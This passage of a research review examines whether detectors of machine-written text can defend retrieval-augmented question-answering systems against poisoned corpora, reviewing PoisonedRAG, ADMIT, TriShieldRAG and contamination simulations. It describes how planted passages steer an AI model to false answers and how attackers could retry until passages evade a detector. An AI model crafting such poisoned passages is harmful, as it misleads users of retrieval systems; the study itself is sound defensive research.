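Pan and colleagues conclude that the high figures are of limited practical use because defenders cannot know in advance which model an attacker will choose. After discovering a first attack, a defender might have suitable examples to train a classifier, which could search the rest of the corpus for more passages from the same source. This would help against an attacker who keeps using the same method, but not against the first attack or anyone who changes the prompt.

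People weren't a good substitute for detectors. Three college students rated 50 passages of the second kind and 50 Wikipedia passages, and were right 57% of the time on average. All three did much better in the second half of the test, so 57% may overstate how well an untrained reader would do.

### Why minimal revisions were the hardest

In the second and fourth methods, the model chooses every word, so a 100-word passage gives the classifier 100 words of evidence. In a revised article, the model changes only a few details, such as numbers and names, and the rest is the original author's wording.

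A statistical detector averages over the whole text, so replacing a few tokens barely changes its score. Suppose human text averages 1.00 on Binoculars and a certain model's text averages 0.80. If the model replaces 5 of the 100 tokens in a human passage, and those 5 look as machine-like as the rest of its writing, the passage will average roughly 0.99. That is well above the threshold of 0.901, so the detector classifies it as human. The replaced tokens may also look less machine-like than this assumes, because a false figure is often a surprising one.

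A detector that scores these passages as human is arguably right about their authorship, since the original author wrote almost all of the words.

On this view, 50.7% is about what one should expect, but the 91.4% with matching data needs explaining. GPT-3.5 may have changed more than the instruction allowed, as models often do when asked for a light edit. The classifier may also have used an accidental feature of the collection. The genuine passages were 100-word slices of longer articles, so many probably began mid-sentence, while the first slice of a model's document begins with a proper opening. A classifier trained and tested on the same collection can exploit such a difference, which would disappear on other data. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

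The ten restatements produced a different kind of failure. A person would immediately notice a list of near-identical sentences, and the classifier trained on matching examples scored 99.8%. The version trained only on encyclopedia-style prose scored 52.6%, although a model had written every word. A detector can therefore miss planted text that is obviously odd if its training data didn't include that kind of oddity.

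Both the classifier and the generator in this study are old. A current commercial classifier, trained on far more varied data, would probably beat 64.8% on passages written entirely by a model. A big improvement is less likely on lightly revised articles, because they contain little evidence for any detector to use.

### Polluted comments on social media

Statistical detectors need no training examples, so they might seem to avoid the problem of unfamiliar attacks. Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection*, tested both kinds of detector on very short texts. They studied software that judges whether a social media post is, for example, fake news or hate speech, using the comments under the post as evidence. An attacker can mislead this software by adding or rewriting comments, much as a planted passage misleads a retrieval system.

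The attacker used Mistral-7B, a small open model, with eleven different instructions. Four were for rewriting existing comments, and seven were for writing new ones of no more than 30 words. Across ten datasets, the new comments reduced the software's performance by up to 14.4%.

Wan and colleagues then ran Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier on the comments. Averaged over the eleven instructions, the AUROC was 74.1% for Fast-DetectGPT, 80.1% for Binoculars and above 99% for DeBERTa, which was trained on comments of the same kind. The table gives results for five of the eleven instructions.

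| Instruction to the model | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the comment | 69.7% | 84.2% | 99.7% |
| Change few details, so that a malicious post seems normal | 70.8% | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| Write new comments on the post | 69.7% | 74.9% | 99.9% |
| Write new comments that make a malicious post seem normal | 80.7% | 86.8% | 99.8% |
| Write new comments that help the post spread fast | 66.1% | 63.1% | 99.9% |

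Despite AUROCs of 74% and 80%, the F1 scores, which depend on a threshold, average about 50% for Binoculars and only 18% for Fast-DetectGPT. The researchers suspect that the comments were too short for methods that rely on token probabilities. That agrees with other tests on short texts, and PoisonedRAG's passages of about 40 words are not much longer.

The instruction also made a large difference. Mistral-7B wrote all the new comments under the same length limit, yet the AUROC of Binoculars ranged from 63% to 87% depending on the comments' purpose. Comments meant to spread a post quickly were the hardest to detect. Wan and colleagues found that these comments were more subjective in tone, which may make them more similar to what people write on social media. An attacker could therefore evade a detector unintentionally, just by asking for a livelier style.

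DeBERTa had the same weakness as the classifier in the Wikipedia test. When the researchers trained it on newly written comments and tested it on rewritten ones, its average score fell to about 68, from at least 96 on the kind of comments it was trained on. The same model wrote both kinds of comments, and only the type of instruction differed. Since the two studies used different generators, classifiers and kinds of text, trained classifiers in general probably learn features of the particular attack in their training data, as well as any broader signs of machine authorship.

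### What recent poisoning studies measured instead

Research on RAG poisoning has grown quickly since then, but most of it tests other kinds of detector. Several of the results look like evidence about detectors of machine-written text, but they need to be interpreted with some care.

*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on systems that check claims against retrieved evidence. Reversing a verdict is harder than making a system name the wrong chief executive, because the system usually retrieves good evidence against the attacker's version along with the planted passage. The attacker first collects such evidence from the web. GPT-4o then writes a passage of at most 50 words to counter it, and a stand-in for the victim's model gives a verdict based on the passage and the evidence. If the verdict is still correct, GPT-4o analyses the failure and tries again, up to 50 times.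 With five planted passages per claim, the attack reversed the verdict in 86% of cases on average when the system retrieved five passages, and in 75% when it retrieved ten, at least half of which were genuine.

In one of several attempts to detect these passages, the researchers ran 15 general-purpose anomaly detectors on the vectors of 100 planted and 100 genuine passages. The best detector classified 68% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This weak result is unsurprising, because anomaly detectors flag vectors that lie far from the others, and a planted passage's vector has to lie close to those of relevant genuine passages for the retriever to return it. The detectors also had no information about authorship, so the result is hardly evidence about how Binoculars or Pangram would have done.

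Wu and colleagues also ran a fake-news classifier called FakeWatch, trained on election news from established outlets and misinformation from sources that others had flagged. It labelled 53 of 2,000 ADMIT passages as fake, and 2 of 2,000 genuine ones. It missed more than 97% of the planted passages, which is normally, and reasonably, described as a failure. But its few flags were strong evidence, because it was about 26 times as likely to flag a planted passage as a genuine one. This likelihood ratio is higher than that of many detectors that catch far more planted passages, although with only two false alarms the true ratio could be quite different.

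The ADMIT passages also varied widely in style. When the researchers had several models argue that KFC has no store in Kentucky, one wrote a short denial that called the stores a marketing campaign, another wrote a breaking-news report with a quotation from the chief executive, and GPT-4o invented a state regulation from July 2023. Eight of the nine models tested never refused a request, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 7% to 23% of requests, depending on the dataset. An attacker can therefore choose from many models and styles. This is a serious problem for a defender who hopes to collect matching examples in advance, because trained classifiers performed poorly when only the instruction changed.

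### A result worse than guessing

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites possibly misleading AUROCs from the original PoisonedRAG experiments for a filter that treats high perplexity as suspicious. The filter scored 25% on Natural Questions and 12% on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages from the search engine Bing.

An AUROC far below 50% means that perplexity does help separate planted passages from genuine ones, but in the opposite direction to the one the filter assumes. On MS MARCO, a randomly chosen planted passage had a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one only 12% of the time. If the defender treats low perplexity as suspicious instead, the two AUROCs become 75% and 88%. This reversed filter is the crudest kind of detector of machine-written text, so the experiment in which the original filter failed is also mild evidence that detecting machine-written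 text can work as a defence.

The low perplexity of the planted passages is only mild evidence. These passages repeat the target question at the front and then answer it in similar words, and repetition lowers perplexity whether a person or a model wrote the text. More importantly, language models wrote almost none of the genuine passages in these collections, so the low perplexity might show only that the attacker used a model.

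TriShieldRAG is a defence with three stages: a filter that screens documents, a trust score for the passages that the retriever returns, and a vote among three language models. The filter includes a term called perplexity, but this term measures how repetitive the words are. On Natural Questions, the defence cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%. When Mohanty and colleagues examined their own result, they found that nearly all of the improvement came from one check in the filter, which looks for the target question word for word. Every planted passage contained the question, so the check gave each one a score of exactly 0.5, the lowest score that the filter blocks.

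When the researchers removed the question from the front of the passages and gave the documents ordinary titles, changing nothing else, the filter passed all 500. The attack succeeded for 62% of the questions, compared with 56% without any defence. The later stages increased the attack's success because the planted passages resembled one another and so received higher trust scores, and the three models then voted based on the same poisoned evidence.

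A person wrote the filter's rule in TriShieldRAG, so the researchers could find out what the filter was responding to. This is much harder to find out with a fine-tuned RoBERTa or DeBERTa classifier. If all the planted passages in a test begin with a question, end neatly, or have about the same length, the classifier can reach 99% from that feature alone, and the problem may go unnoticed until an attacker writes differently.

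### Detectors that ignore authorship

Other recent work looks for the effect of a planted passage, regardless of who wrote it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, which starts when a user reports a wrong answer, such as Tim Cook being the head of OpenAI. RAGOrigin sorts the corpus by similarity to the question and divides it into groups, each as large as the number of passages the retrieval system normally returns. It then has the language model answer the question from each group in turn. It stops once enough groups no longer produce the wrong answer, and keeps only the passages examined so far as suspects.

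RAGOrigin then scores each of these passages on how similar its vector is to the question's, how closely its meaning matches the question, and how strongly it steers the model towards the wrong answer. It averages the three scores and clusters the passages into two groups, so nobody has to set a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested it against 15 attacks on seven datasets, one with 16.7 million texts, and report high accuracy throughout.

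None of the three scores depends on who wrote the passage, so they should work equally well on a false article written by a person. But RAGOrigin works only after someone notices a wrong answer. It might also flag an outdated page written in good faith, which can be just as similar to the question and have just as much influence on the answer.

In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) examine the answering model while it writes. They found that answers based on planted documents often have lower perplexity than ordinary answers, meaning the model is often more confident when an attack succeeds. Their detector, D-SCAN, instead measures the model's attention over the retrieved documents, which is normally spread out but concentrates on the planted ones during an attack. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) uses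 PoisonedRAG passages for 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article. It has a model summarise the retrieved passages, then examines the summary's vector and the model's uncertainty and internal activations.

These directions are promising, but no one seems to have published a test of a current authorship detector, such as Pangram 4, on the passages from PoisonedRAG or ADMIT.

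### When every machine-written passage is a planted one

Such a test would take few resources to run, but the obvious version would give a misleading answer because of a problem that already affects the existing tests.

In the Wikipedia test, the genuine passages came from a 2018 copy of the site, and a model had written or altered all the planted ones. The collections in the PoisonedRAG tests are of a similar age. Wan and colleagues compared people's comments with comments that a model had written or rewritten as part of an attack. In all these cases, a detector can separate planted from genuine text just by recognising machine authorship, because only the planted text is machine-written. A high score could therefore equally come from a detector that finds attacks or from one that flags all machine-written text.

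A little algebra shows what the tests leave out. Let h be the share of legitimate passages that are machine-written. Let A be the detector's AUROC for planted passages against human-written ones, and B its AUROC for planted passages against harmless machine-written ones. The AUROC that matters to the defender, for planted against all legitimate passages, is the weighted average

AUROC = (1 − h) × A + h × B

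The controlled tests set h to zero, so they measure A but not B. If a detector responds only to authorship, it can't tell planted passages from harmless machine-written ones, so B is 50%. In the best case from the Wikipedia test for a document supporting the wrong answer, A is 99.7%. If a tenth of the legitimate passages are machine-written, the AUROC falls to about 95%, and if half are, to about 75%, although the detector is as accurate as before.

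The existing data contain two hints about whether B is really near 50%. The first is in Wan and colleagues' results. Two of their eleven instructions involve no deception. One has the model rephrase a comment, and the other has it write comments on a post. The rephrased comments, which added no false details, had an AUROC of 84.2% on Binoculars and 99.7% on DeBERTa. For the three instructions that had the model rewrite comments with a hostile purpose, AUROC was between 78.9% and 83.5% on Binoculars, and 99.5% or 99.6% on DeBERTa. These two detectors picked out harmless rewrites at least as easily as hostile ones. Fast-DetectGPT picked out harmless rewrites less easily, with an AUROC of 69.7% on them and between 70.8% and 78.6% on the hostile ones. These results don't measure B directly, because nobody compared the harmless and hostile rewrites with each other. Since the detectors disagree,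 the results are only weak evidence that malice makes no difference.

The second hint comes from passages that the Wikipedia test left out. Pan and colleagues' first method had GPT-3.5 answer each question as well as it could, which produced about 4,100 passages for the Natural Questions items. Planting these lowered the best system's accuracy only from 49.7% to 47.4%, so most of them probably did little harm. They came from the same model as the deliberately false passages, answered the same questions, and used a nearly identical prompt, so they would have made an almost ideal control group. But the researchers ran the detector only on passages from the three deliberate methods. A classifier that scored 99.7% on documents written to support a wrong answer would very likely have flagged most of the honest ones too.

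### Tests that include truthful machine-written text

Fake news researchers faced this problem earlier. In their stylometry study, Schuster and colleagues put machine-written text in both the true and false groups, and their detector's accuracy fell from about 94% to 71%. The drop shows how much of a detector's apparent accuracy can come from recognizing machine-written text rather than false text.

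In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), Jinyan Su and colleagues tested fake-news detectors on true and false articles written by both humans and machines. Many of the detectors tended to label machine-written articles as fake and often classified human-written fake news as genuine, so their results depended partly on authorship. The researchers reduced this bias by adding real news paraphrased by a model to the training data, which gave the detectors examples of true machine-written text. Accuracy improved on both human-written and machine-written news.

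Someone defending a retrieval system might buy a "misinformation filter" that scores well on planted passages without realising that it works by recognising machine-written prose. Not every such filter rejects machine-written text, though. FakeWatch accepted nearly all of the ADMIT passages, all of which GPT-4o had written. Perhaps short, factual passages look less like the fake news in FakeWatch's training data than full articles do.

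The next step would be to use this design on poisoned corpora, and most of the materials already exist. For each dataset, the PoisonedRAG release contains 100 target questions, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer and five planted passages. For every question, a researcher could give the model that wrote the planted passages the same prompt, with the correct answer in place of the wrong one. The resulting harmless passages would match the planted ones in author, length, topic and structure, and differ only in the answer they support. Genuine passages from the corpus would supply the legitimate human-written group. For the planted human-written group, volunteers could write false passages by hand or change a name in a real article.

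The researcher would then report a separate AUROC for planted passages against each legitimate group, and the share of each group that the detector flags at one fixed threshold. It would also be sensible to keep some attacks and generating models out of the training data entirely and test on those, since every classifier tested this way did much worse on attacks or models it had not been trained on.

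A detector that judges only authorship would probably score close to 50% at telling planted passages from harmless machine-written ones. A statistical detector could score slightly lower, because the two passages would differ mainly in the name they give, and the more surprising false name would make the planted passage look less machine-written.

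## Simulations that filter machine-written text out of a question-answering system

Controlled tests measure whether a detector can pick out certain passages, but not whether deleting those passages improves a system's answers. A deleted passage may have contained an error, or it may have been the only one with the right answer. To find the net effect, researchers have simulated question-answering systems whose corpora gradually fill with machine-written text, and compared the answers with and without a filter. Most of these simulations contain only contamination, in which models write passages meant to be useful and nobody is trying to mislead the system.

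### How human-written text disappears from the results

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, started with a human-written corpus and 800 questions, 200 each from Natural Questions, WebQuestions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Five language models each wrote a background document of about 100 words for every question, and the researchers added these to the corpus. In every later round, the system retrieved five passages for each question, each model wrote a new document based on them, and the new documents joined the corpus.

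The machine-written documents improved retrieval at first. With BM25 as the retriever, the share of TriviaQA questions with the right answer in the top five passages rose from 62.5% to 82%. But between the first round and the tenth, the same measure fell by about a fifth on Natural Questions and PopQA, averaged over the retrieval methods. By the end, human-written documents made up less than 10% of the top 50 results.

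Answer accuracy hardly changed, because the results had split into two groups. When the models answered a question correctly, almost all of the top five passages came to contain the right answer, but when they answered incorrectly, almost none did, because the models' passages outranked the correct human-written ones. Chen and colleagues compare this to the spiral of silence, a 1974 theory that people who hold unpopular opinions stop voicing them, which makes those opinions seem even rarer.

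Chen and colleagues then filtered the search results with a RoBERTa classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's answers. The system used only the first five passages that the classifier labelled human-written. After ten rounds, more than 30% of the top five passages on Natural Questions were actually human-written, whereas without the filter such passages had vanished within the first few rounds. But the answers became less accurate on all four question sets, by more than 14% on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues suspect that the classifier was removing useful human-written passages. Removing machine-written passages may also have reduced accuracy, since they had greatly improved retrieval on TriviaQA. A second filter, which removed passages that were too similar to others in the top five regardless of authorship, maintained or improved accuracy.

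### Ten rounds with better detectors

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Text May Harm Your Retrieval!*, tested whether a better detector would avoid this loss. They used the same four question sets and 2018 copy of Wikipedia as Pan and colleagues, again with 200 questions from each set. Their simulation had ten rounds, each with five phases.

1. **Retrieval:** the system finds and reranks 100 passages for each question.
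2. **Filtering:** the detector removes every passage that it rates as more likely machine-written than human-written.
3. **Evaluation:** three language models (a Llama model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o-mini) answer the question using the five highest-ranked passages that remain.
4. **Generation:** each model writes a new passage for the question.
5. **Index update:** the new passages join the corpus.

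In the generation phase, the software picks one of four methods at random. The model writes using only its training, writes using both its training and the retrieved passages, rewrites one retrieved passage, or rewrites one to make it more relevant to the question.

One question is who Ben has a baby with in the British soap opera *EastEnders*. The answer is Lola Pearce. Writing from memory, a model described the series in general without answering the question. Given the retrieved passages, it wrote that Ben has a son called Lex, but the character has a daughter called Lexi. One rewritten passage listed the actors who have played Ben, and the other covered his relationship with a different character. All four passages are fluent and none gives the answer, though nobody meant them to mislead.

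The three models add 2,400 passages per round. By the tenth evaluation, the corpus contains 21,600 new passages, or 27 for each question, which make up only about 0.1% of the corpus. Without a filter, these passages take up most of the top 20 results because the models wrote them for these exact questions. PoisonedRAG works in very large corpora for the same reason.

The table shows results from the tenth round. The last column is the share of responses that contain the right answer word for word, which the researchers call exact match.

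| Filter | Machine-written text in its training data | Human-written share of the top 20 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.3% | 60.4% |
| Off-the-shelf detector | ChatGPT's answers to questions | 56.4% | 59.5% |
| Fine-tuned detector | Passages written from memory | 73.7% | 61.1% |
| RAD | Passages from all four methods, based on mixed sources | 96.7% | 63.4% |

RAD is the researchers' own training method. In the first round, before any machine-written text had entered the corpus, the unfiltered system scored 64.4% on average. Contamination therefore lowered its score by four percentage points, and RAD prevented three points of that drop. A stricter measure, which also requires the response to support the right answer, gives much lower scores but a similar difference, with 40.9% without a filter and 43.8% with RAD.

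The differences between the first three rows are small. One percentage point is only 8 of the 800 questions, so the off-the-shelf detector may be no worse than having no filter. RAD's advantage is more convincing, and it hardly depends on the type of detector. With the same training data, another classifier reached 62.9%, and Fast-DetectGPT reached 63.0%. Filtering was also fast because the detector checked only the 100 candidates for each question. Processing these 80,000 passages took about five minutes per round.

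The off-the-shelf detector's false alarms probably explain its poor result. In the first round, when people had written the whole corpus, it flagged 7% of the passages. If such errors are independent, the system loses at least one of its five best passages for about 30% of questions (1 − 0.93⁵), and a lower-ranked passage takes its place. The detector also missed much of the machine-written text, which still made up 44% of the top 20 passages in the tenth round.

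### Why detection became harder

The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect at first but later declined on some kinds of text. The table shows the share of machine-written passages that it and RAD detected. The last column gives the relative fall in exact match by the tenth round in separate runs without a filter, where the models used only one method throughout.

| How the model wrote the passage | Fine-tuned, round 1 | Fine-tuned, round 10 | RAD, round 10 | Fall in exact match |
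|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 9.4% |
| From retrieved passages and memory | 98.9% | 86.0% | 96.6% | 8.3% |
| By rewriting a passage | 99.3% | 90.6% | 98.0% | 3.6% |
| By rewriting a passage to fit the question | 99.3% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 6.6% |

Passages written from memory work like a control group. The model writes them without reading the corpus, so they stay the same while the corpus changes, and their detection rate stays at 99.9%. The other three methods start from retrieved text, which is all human-written in the first round but later includes earlier machine output.

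To measure how this affects the wording, Huang, Zhu and colleagues computed the average log-likelihood of the retrieved passages under OPT-1.3B, a small open language model. Machine-written passages from the second round were clearly more predictable than human ones. In later rounds the two distributions moved closer together, and the same happened when a newer model did the scoring. A detector that relies on predictability therefore becomes less able to distinguish machine-written passages from human ones as the rounds continue.

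The researchers attribute the drift to the mixed sources. This explanation seems plausible but incomplete, because the first machine-written passages also drew on human text, and the detector caught almost all of them. Repeated rewriting by different models may matter as much as the mixed sources.

RAD's training data includes this drift. Both RAD and the fine-tuned detector were trained on 30,000 human-written and 30,000 machine-written passages. For the fine-tuned detector, a Llama model wrote all of the machine-written passages from memory. For RAD, the same model wrote 7,500 passages by each of the four methods, in two steps. It first wrote passages from human text, then wrote the training passages from a mixture of human text and those first passages.

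The second step was essential. A version that stopped after the first step, using all four methods without mixing the sources, detected only 88.4% of the passages written from retrieved text in the tenth round, barely more than the fine-tuned detector.

A third step made the detector worse. It raised the detection rate on the hardest passages only from 96.6% to 96.8%, while the share of human-written passages it wrongly flagged rose from 0.3% to 6.2%. By then, the machine-written training passages resembled human text so closely that a classifier could recognise them only by also flagging a good deal of human text. Exact match in the tenth round fell from 63.4% to 61.7%. Since the two versions of the detector catch machine-written text about equally well, this comparison is the study's best evidence that false alarms reduce accuracy.

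RAD's result comes from favourable conditions. Its training passages used the same Wikipedia text and the same four prompts as the simulation, and one of the three generators was also a Llama model. The human passages in the training data averaged 145 tokens and the machine-written ones about 122, so the classifier could have used length as a clue. It still had a high detection rate on text from Qwen and GPT-4o-mini, which it had not seen in training. But the classifier that Pan and colleagues trained was also excellent on data like its training data and much worse on other data. The 96.7% probably applies only to a defender who knows roughly how the machine-written text was produced.

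### Why machine-written text ranks so high

Relevance explains much of the takeover in these simulations, but some retrievers also seem to rank machine-written text higher when the content is the same. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 rewrite every passage in two collections without changing its meaning, then searched the originals and rewrites together. Human raters judged the two versions equally relevant in all 50 pairs they compared from a collection of scientific abstracts.

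The table shows how often each version of a relevant abstract came first in the results.

| Ranking method | Original first | Rewrite first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE, which compares vectors | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| monoT5, a reranker | 19.7% | 39.7% |

Dai and colleagues called this tendency source bias. It was strongest in the reranker, although BM25, which supplied the reranker's candidates, had the opposite bias.

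Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, proposed that retrievers treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word). Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which the retriever ANCE scored as more relevant. They then estimated the effect of perplexity with a two-stage regression, which first predicts a passage's perplexity from whether a machine wrote it, then predicts its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Lower perplexity was estimated to raise the score in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and the effect was statistically significant in 10 of those. The method assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If machine-written text also differs in another way that affects the score, such as staying closer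 to its main topic, the regression wrongly attributes the effect of that difference to perplexity.

Two later papers trace the bias to training instead. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested retrievers before and after training on human relevance judgments. Before this training, the retriever Contriever ranked the original abstract first more often than the rewrite (27.7% to 22.7%). After training on MS MARCO, a dataset in which people marked the relevant passages for each query, it ranked the rewrite first more often (31.0% to 24.0%). When they measured perplexity with the retriever's own network, the version with lower perplexity got the higher relevance score only about half the time, which is what chance would produce.

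*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance judgments ranked machine-written text above human-written text on all 14 datasets, though not always significantly. The other eight gave mixed results. In MS MARCO, passages that people marked as relevant have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to treat these features as signs of relevance will also favour machine-written text. Perplexity alone can't be the main cause, since its correlation with the relevance scores was only about −0.02 to −0.03.

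An attacker who uses a language model may therefore get a small ranking advantage without extra effort, depending on the retriever. The MS MARCO finding also suggests a problem for filters, though nobody seems to have tested for it. If relevant human-written passages are more predictable than irrelevant ones, a detector that relies on perplexity will probably mistake the relevant ones for machine-written text more often.

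### What a perfect filter would remove

Even an error-free detector can make answers worse, because machine-written passages are sometimes better than the human-written ones they displace. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) report figures that show how much this might matter. They took 1,000 MS MARCO questions, collected ten web pages for each from Google, and added machine-written pages one at a time until there were 20 per question.

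GPT-5-nano wrote all of these pages, in two versions. For the first, it imitated a content farm, combining several of the Google pages into one article optimised for search. For the second, it wrote an engaging draft without using those pages and then replaced names and figures with plausible wrong ones. A larger model judged 52% of the Google pages correct, compared with 67% of the content-farm pages and 38% of the altered ones.

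If people wrote all the Google pages, a perfect filter for machine-written text would remove every added page and restore the system to its original state. Comparing accuracy before and after the pages were added therefore shows the effect of such a filter.

| Added pages | Ranking method | Correct answers with the added pages | After deleting them all | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content farm | BM25 | 67.7% | 68.2% | +0.5 |
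| Content farm | Language model | 70.2% | 68.4% | −1.8 |
| Altered facts | BM25 | 65.6% | 68.2% | +2.6 |
| Altered facts | Language model | 67.9% | 68.4% | +0.5 |

These changes are small for 1,000 questions, and their direction depends on what the machine-written pages contain. When the language model did the ranking, content-farm pages made up about 80% of the top ten results in the first version, but altered pages made up less than 0.1% in the second. The model separated two kinds of text by the same author, which an authorship detector can't do. It may have done so without recognising the errors, because the pages also came from different sources. The content-farm pages drew on pages that already ranked well, while the altered ones began as clickbait.

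A system could also keep the passages that a detector flags and treat them differently. Huang, Zhu and colleagues suggest fact-checking these passages and showing the accurate ones to the user as optional references, without letting the answering model use them. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that three language models tended to favour sources labelled as human-written over those labelled as AI-written when attributing their answers. Labelling a flagged passage as AI-written might therefore reduce its influence while keeping it available, though a false alarm would count against an honest human author.

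### From contamination to planted passages

Chen and colleagues ran one version of their simulation that comes close to poisoning. They replaced the harmless first documents with ones that five models wrote, meant to support a chosen wrong answer to each question. Only about half to two-thirds of these documents supported that answer, depending on the question set. The simulation then continued as before, with no more planted documents. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the system gave the planted answer more often than the right one, and the planted answer's influence weakened only slightly over the later rounds. The system was most resistant with BM25 as the retriever.

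An authorship filter could help here because the models read the planted documents and wrote new ones, some of which repeated the false answer. Deleting only the attacker's documents would leave these new documents in place, while a filter for machine-written text can remove both. Chen and colleagues did not run their filters on this version, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

False alarms also do harm when the filter is used against poisoning, because they remove legitimate passages whether or not there is an attack. This harm may even matter more than in the simulations, where contamination affects every question and the filter can therefore help with each one. An attacker may target only a few questions, and for all the others the filter can only delete legitimate text. On today's web, some of that text will be machine-written, whereas the original corpus in the simulation by Huang,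 Zhu and colleagues was entirely human-written.

With RAD, 96.7% of the top 20 results are human-written, so machine-written text still makes up 3.3%, or about two passages for every three questions. Contamination at that level does little damage, since most such passages are harmless and the system has plenty of other evidence. Planted passages are a greater risk at the same level, because in the PoisonedRAG experiments a single one was often enough to change the answer.

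Detection also depends on how a passage was written. PoisonedRAG passages resemble those written from memory, which all the trained detectors in the table caught most easily. ADMIT passages respond to real evidence from the web, so they are closer to passages written from retrieved text, which had the lowest detection rate.

The main limitation of these simulations is that the models keep using the same prompts however many of their passages the filter deletes. An attacker with a copy of the detector, or a similar one, could generate passages until one gets through. If the tries are independent and the detector catches 86% of passages, as the fine-tuned detector did in the tenth round with passages written from retrieved text, the attacker needs about seven tries on average for each passage that gets through. Against RAD, which caught 96.6%, the attacker would need about 29, so planting five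 passages for one question would take roughly 150 requests to a language model. That is many more than PoisonedRAG needed, but still affordable for anyone who cares about the answer to a particular question.

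## Measurements of the web and the arithmetic of false alarms

Companies, publishers and hobbyists have been putting model-written pages online for about four years, and a detector flags those pages along with anything an attacker plants. The value of a flag therefore depends on h, the share of legitimate passages that are machine-written. Several large studies from 2026 help estimate h, although they counted websites or pages rather than passages.

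### Mostly machine-written websites

He and Govindan designed their system, DeGenTWeb, to judge whole websites because Binoculars makes too many mistakes on single pages. Applying a threshold to individual scores caught only 87% of the pages on machine-written test sites. But if one person or one model wrote most of a site, the correct scores outnumber the wrong ones once enough pages have been scored.

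The system first extracts the main text of each page, leaving out menus and footers. It then discards pages that are not in English, have fewer than 200 tokens, consist largely of lists or repeated lines, or share more than half of their text with other pages on the site. Binoculars scores 15 of the remaining pages, and the system reduces the 15 scores to nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th in steps of ten. A linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a cut-off and one weight for each percentile, then classifies the site as mostly machine-written or not.

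For human-written examples, He and Govindan used 10,000 sites from October 2014 in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. For machine-written examples, they took 1,172 of these sites, had a model briefly describe each page, and had the same model write a new page from the description alone. They trained the classifier on half of the sites and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 30 random splits. The table gives error rates that the classifier did not exceed in nine out of ten splits.

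| Version of the system | Human-written sites wrongly flagged | Machine-written sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| One page per site, all filters | 0.70% | 15.2% |
| 15 pages per site, English filter only | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| 15 pages per site, all filters | 0.12% | 1.5% |

So choosing suitable pages helped about as much as averaging over many of them. In another test, models polished the text of 328 human-written sites, and the system flagged at most three of them in any split. Its count of model-written sites therefore mostly excludes those where a model only improved the wording.

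He and Govindan then sampled about 1.3 million sites that Common Crawl had archived between January 2020 and July 2026. Only 117,069 of them, or 9%, had 15 usable pages, and 7.3% of those were mostly machine-written. The share is much higher among new sites. The researchers estimated each site's age roughly, using the earliest date on which Common Crawl had archived any of its sampled pages. Of the sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022, 2.0% were mostly machine-written. The share reached 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and was 20.9% for the first half of 2026. The last figure describes only the newest sites and is based on just 2,839 of them.

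They also studied search results. Between February and August 2025 they sent Bing 10,000 queries, each the title of a random article from the how-to site wikiHow, and collected the top 20 results. Of the 18,169 sites with enough usable pages, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. For 44% of the queries, at least one such site was in the top ten. Bing hardly seemed to rank these sites lower. Their median position was 12, compared with 11 for other sites.

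### Why these figures are lower bounds

The main reason is that Binoculars fails on text from the newest models. As described earlier, it missed every test site by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and several others, so it must also miss real sites built with these models. He and Govindan suspect that this explains the dip after early 2025. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which relied mainly on a different detector, supports this explanation. It found that the share of machine-written pages grew by 8.1 percentage points a year after January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before, so a real decline among new sites is unlikely.

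The system also leaves out sites that mix human and machine-written text. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with dated pages from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On 14% of them, the later pages had clearly lower, more machine-like scores than the earlier ones. When they shuffled the dates at random, about 1% of sites showed the same pattern. Many of the sites that changed still had too many old pages to count as mostly machine-written, but a retrieval system that fetched a recent page from one of them would probably get machine-written text.

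False positives raise the estimate, but only slightly. At a rate of 0.12%, the system would have wrongly flagged about 130 sites in the Common Crawl sample, out of the 8,526 it flagged in total.

More seriously, the lower bound applies only to sites that the system could classify. The other 91% had too little English prose to classify, and their share of machine-written text could be higher or lower.

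### Estimates from 10% to 50%

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure. They ran a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 archive through Open Pangram, a free detector from the company behind Pangram. The detector found significant signs of machine writing on 10% of the pages.

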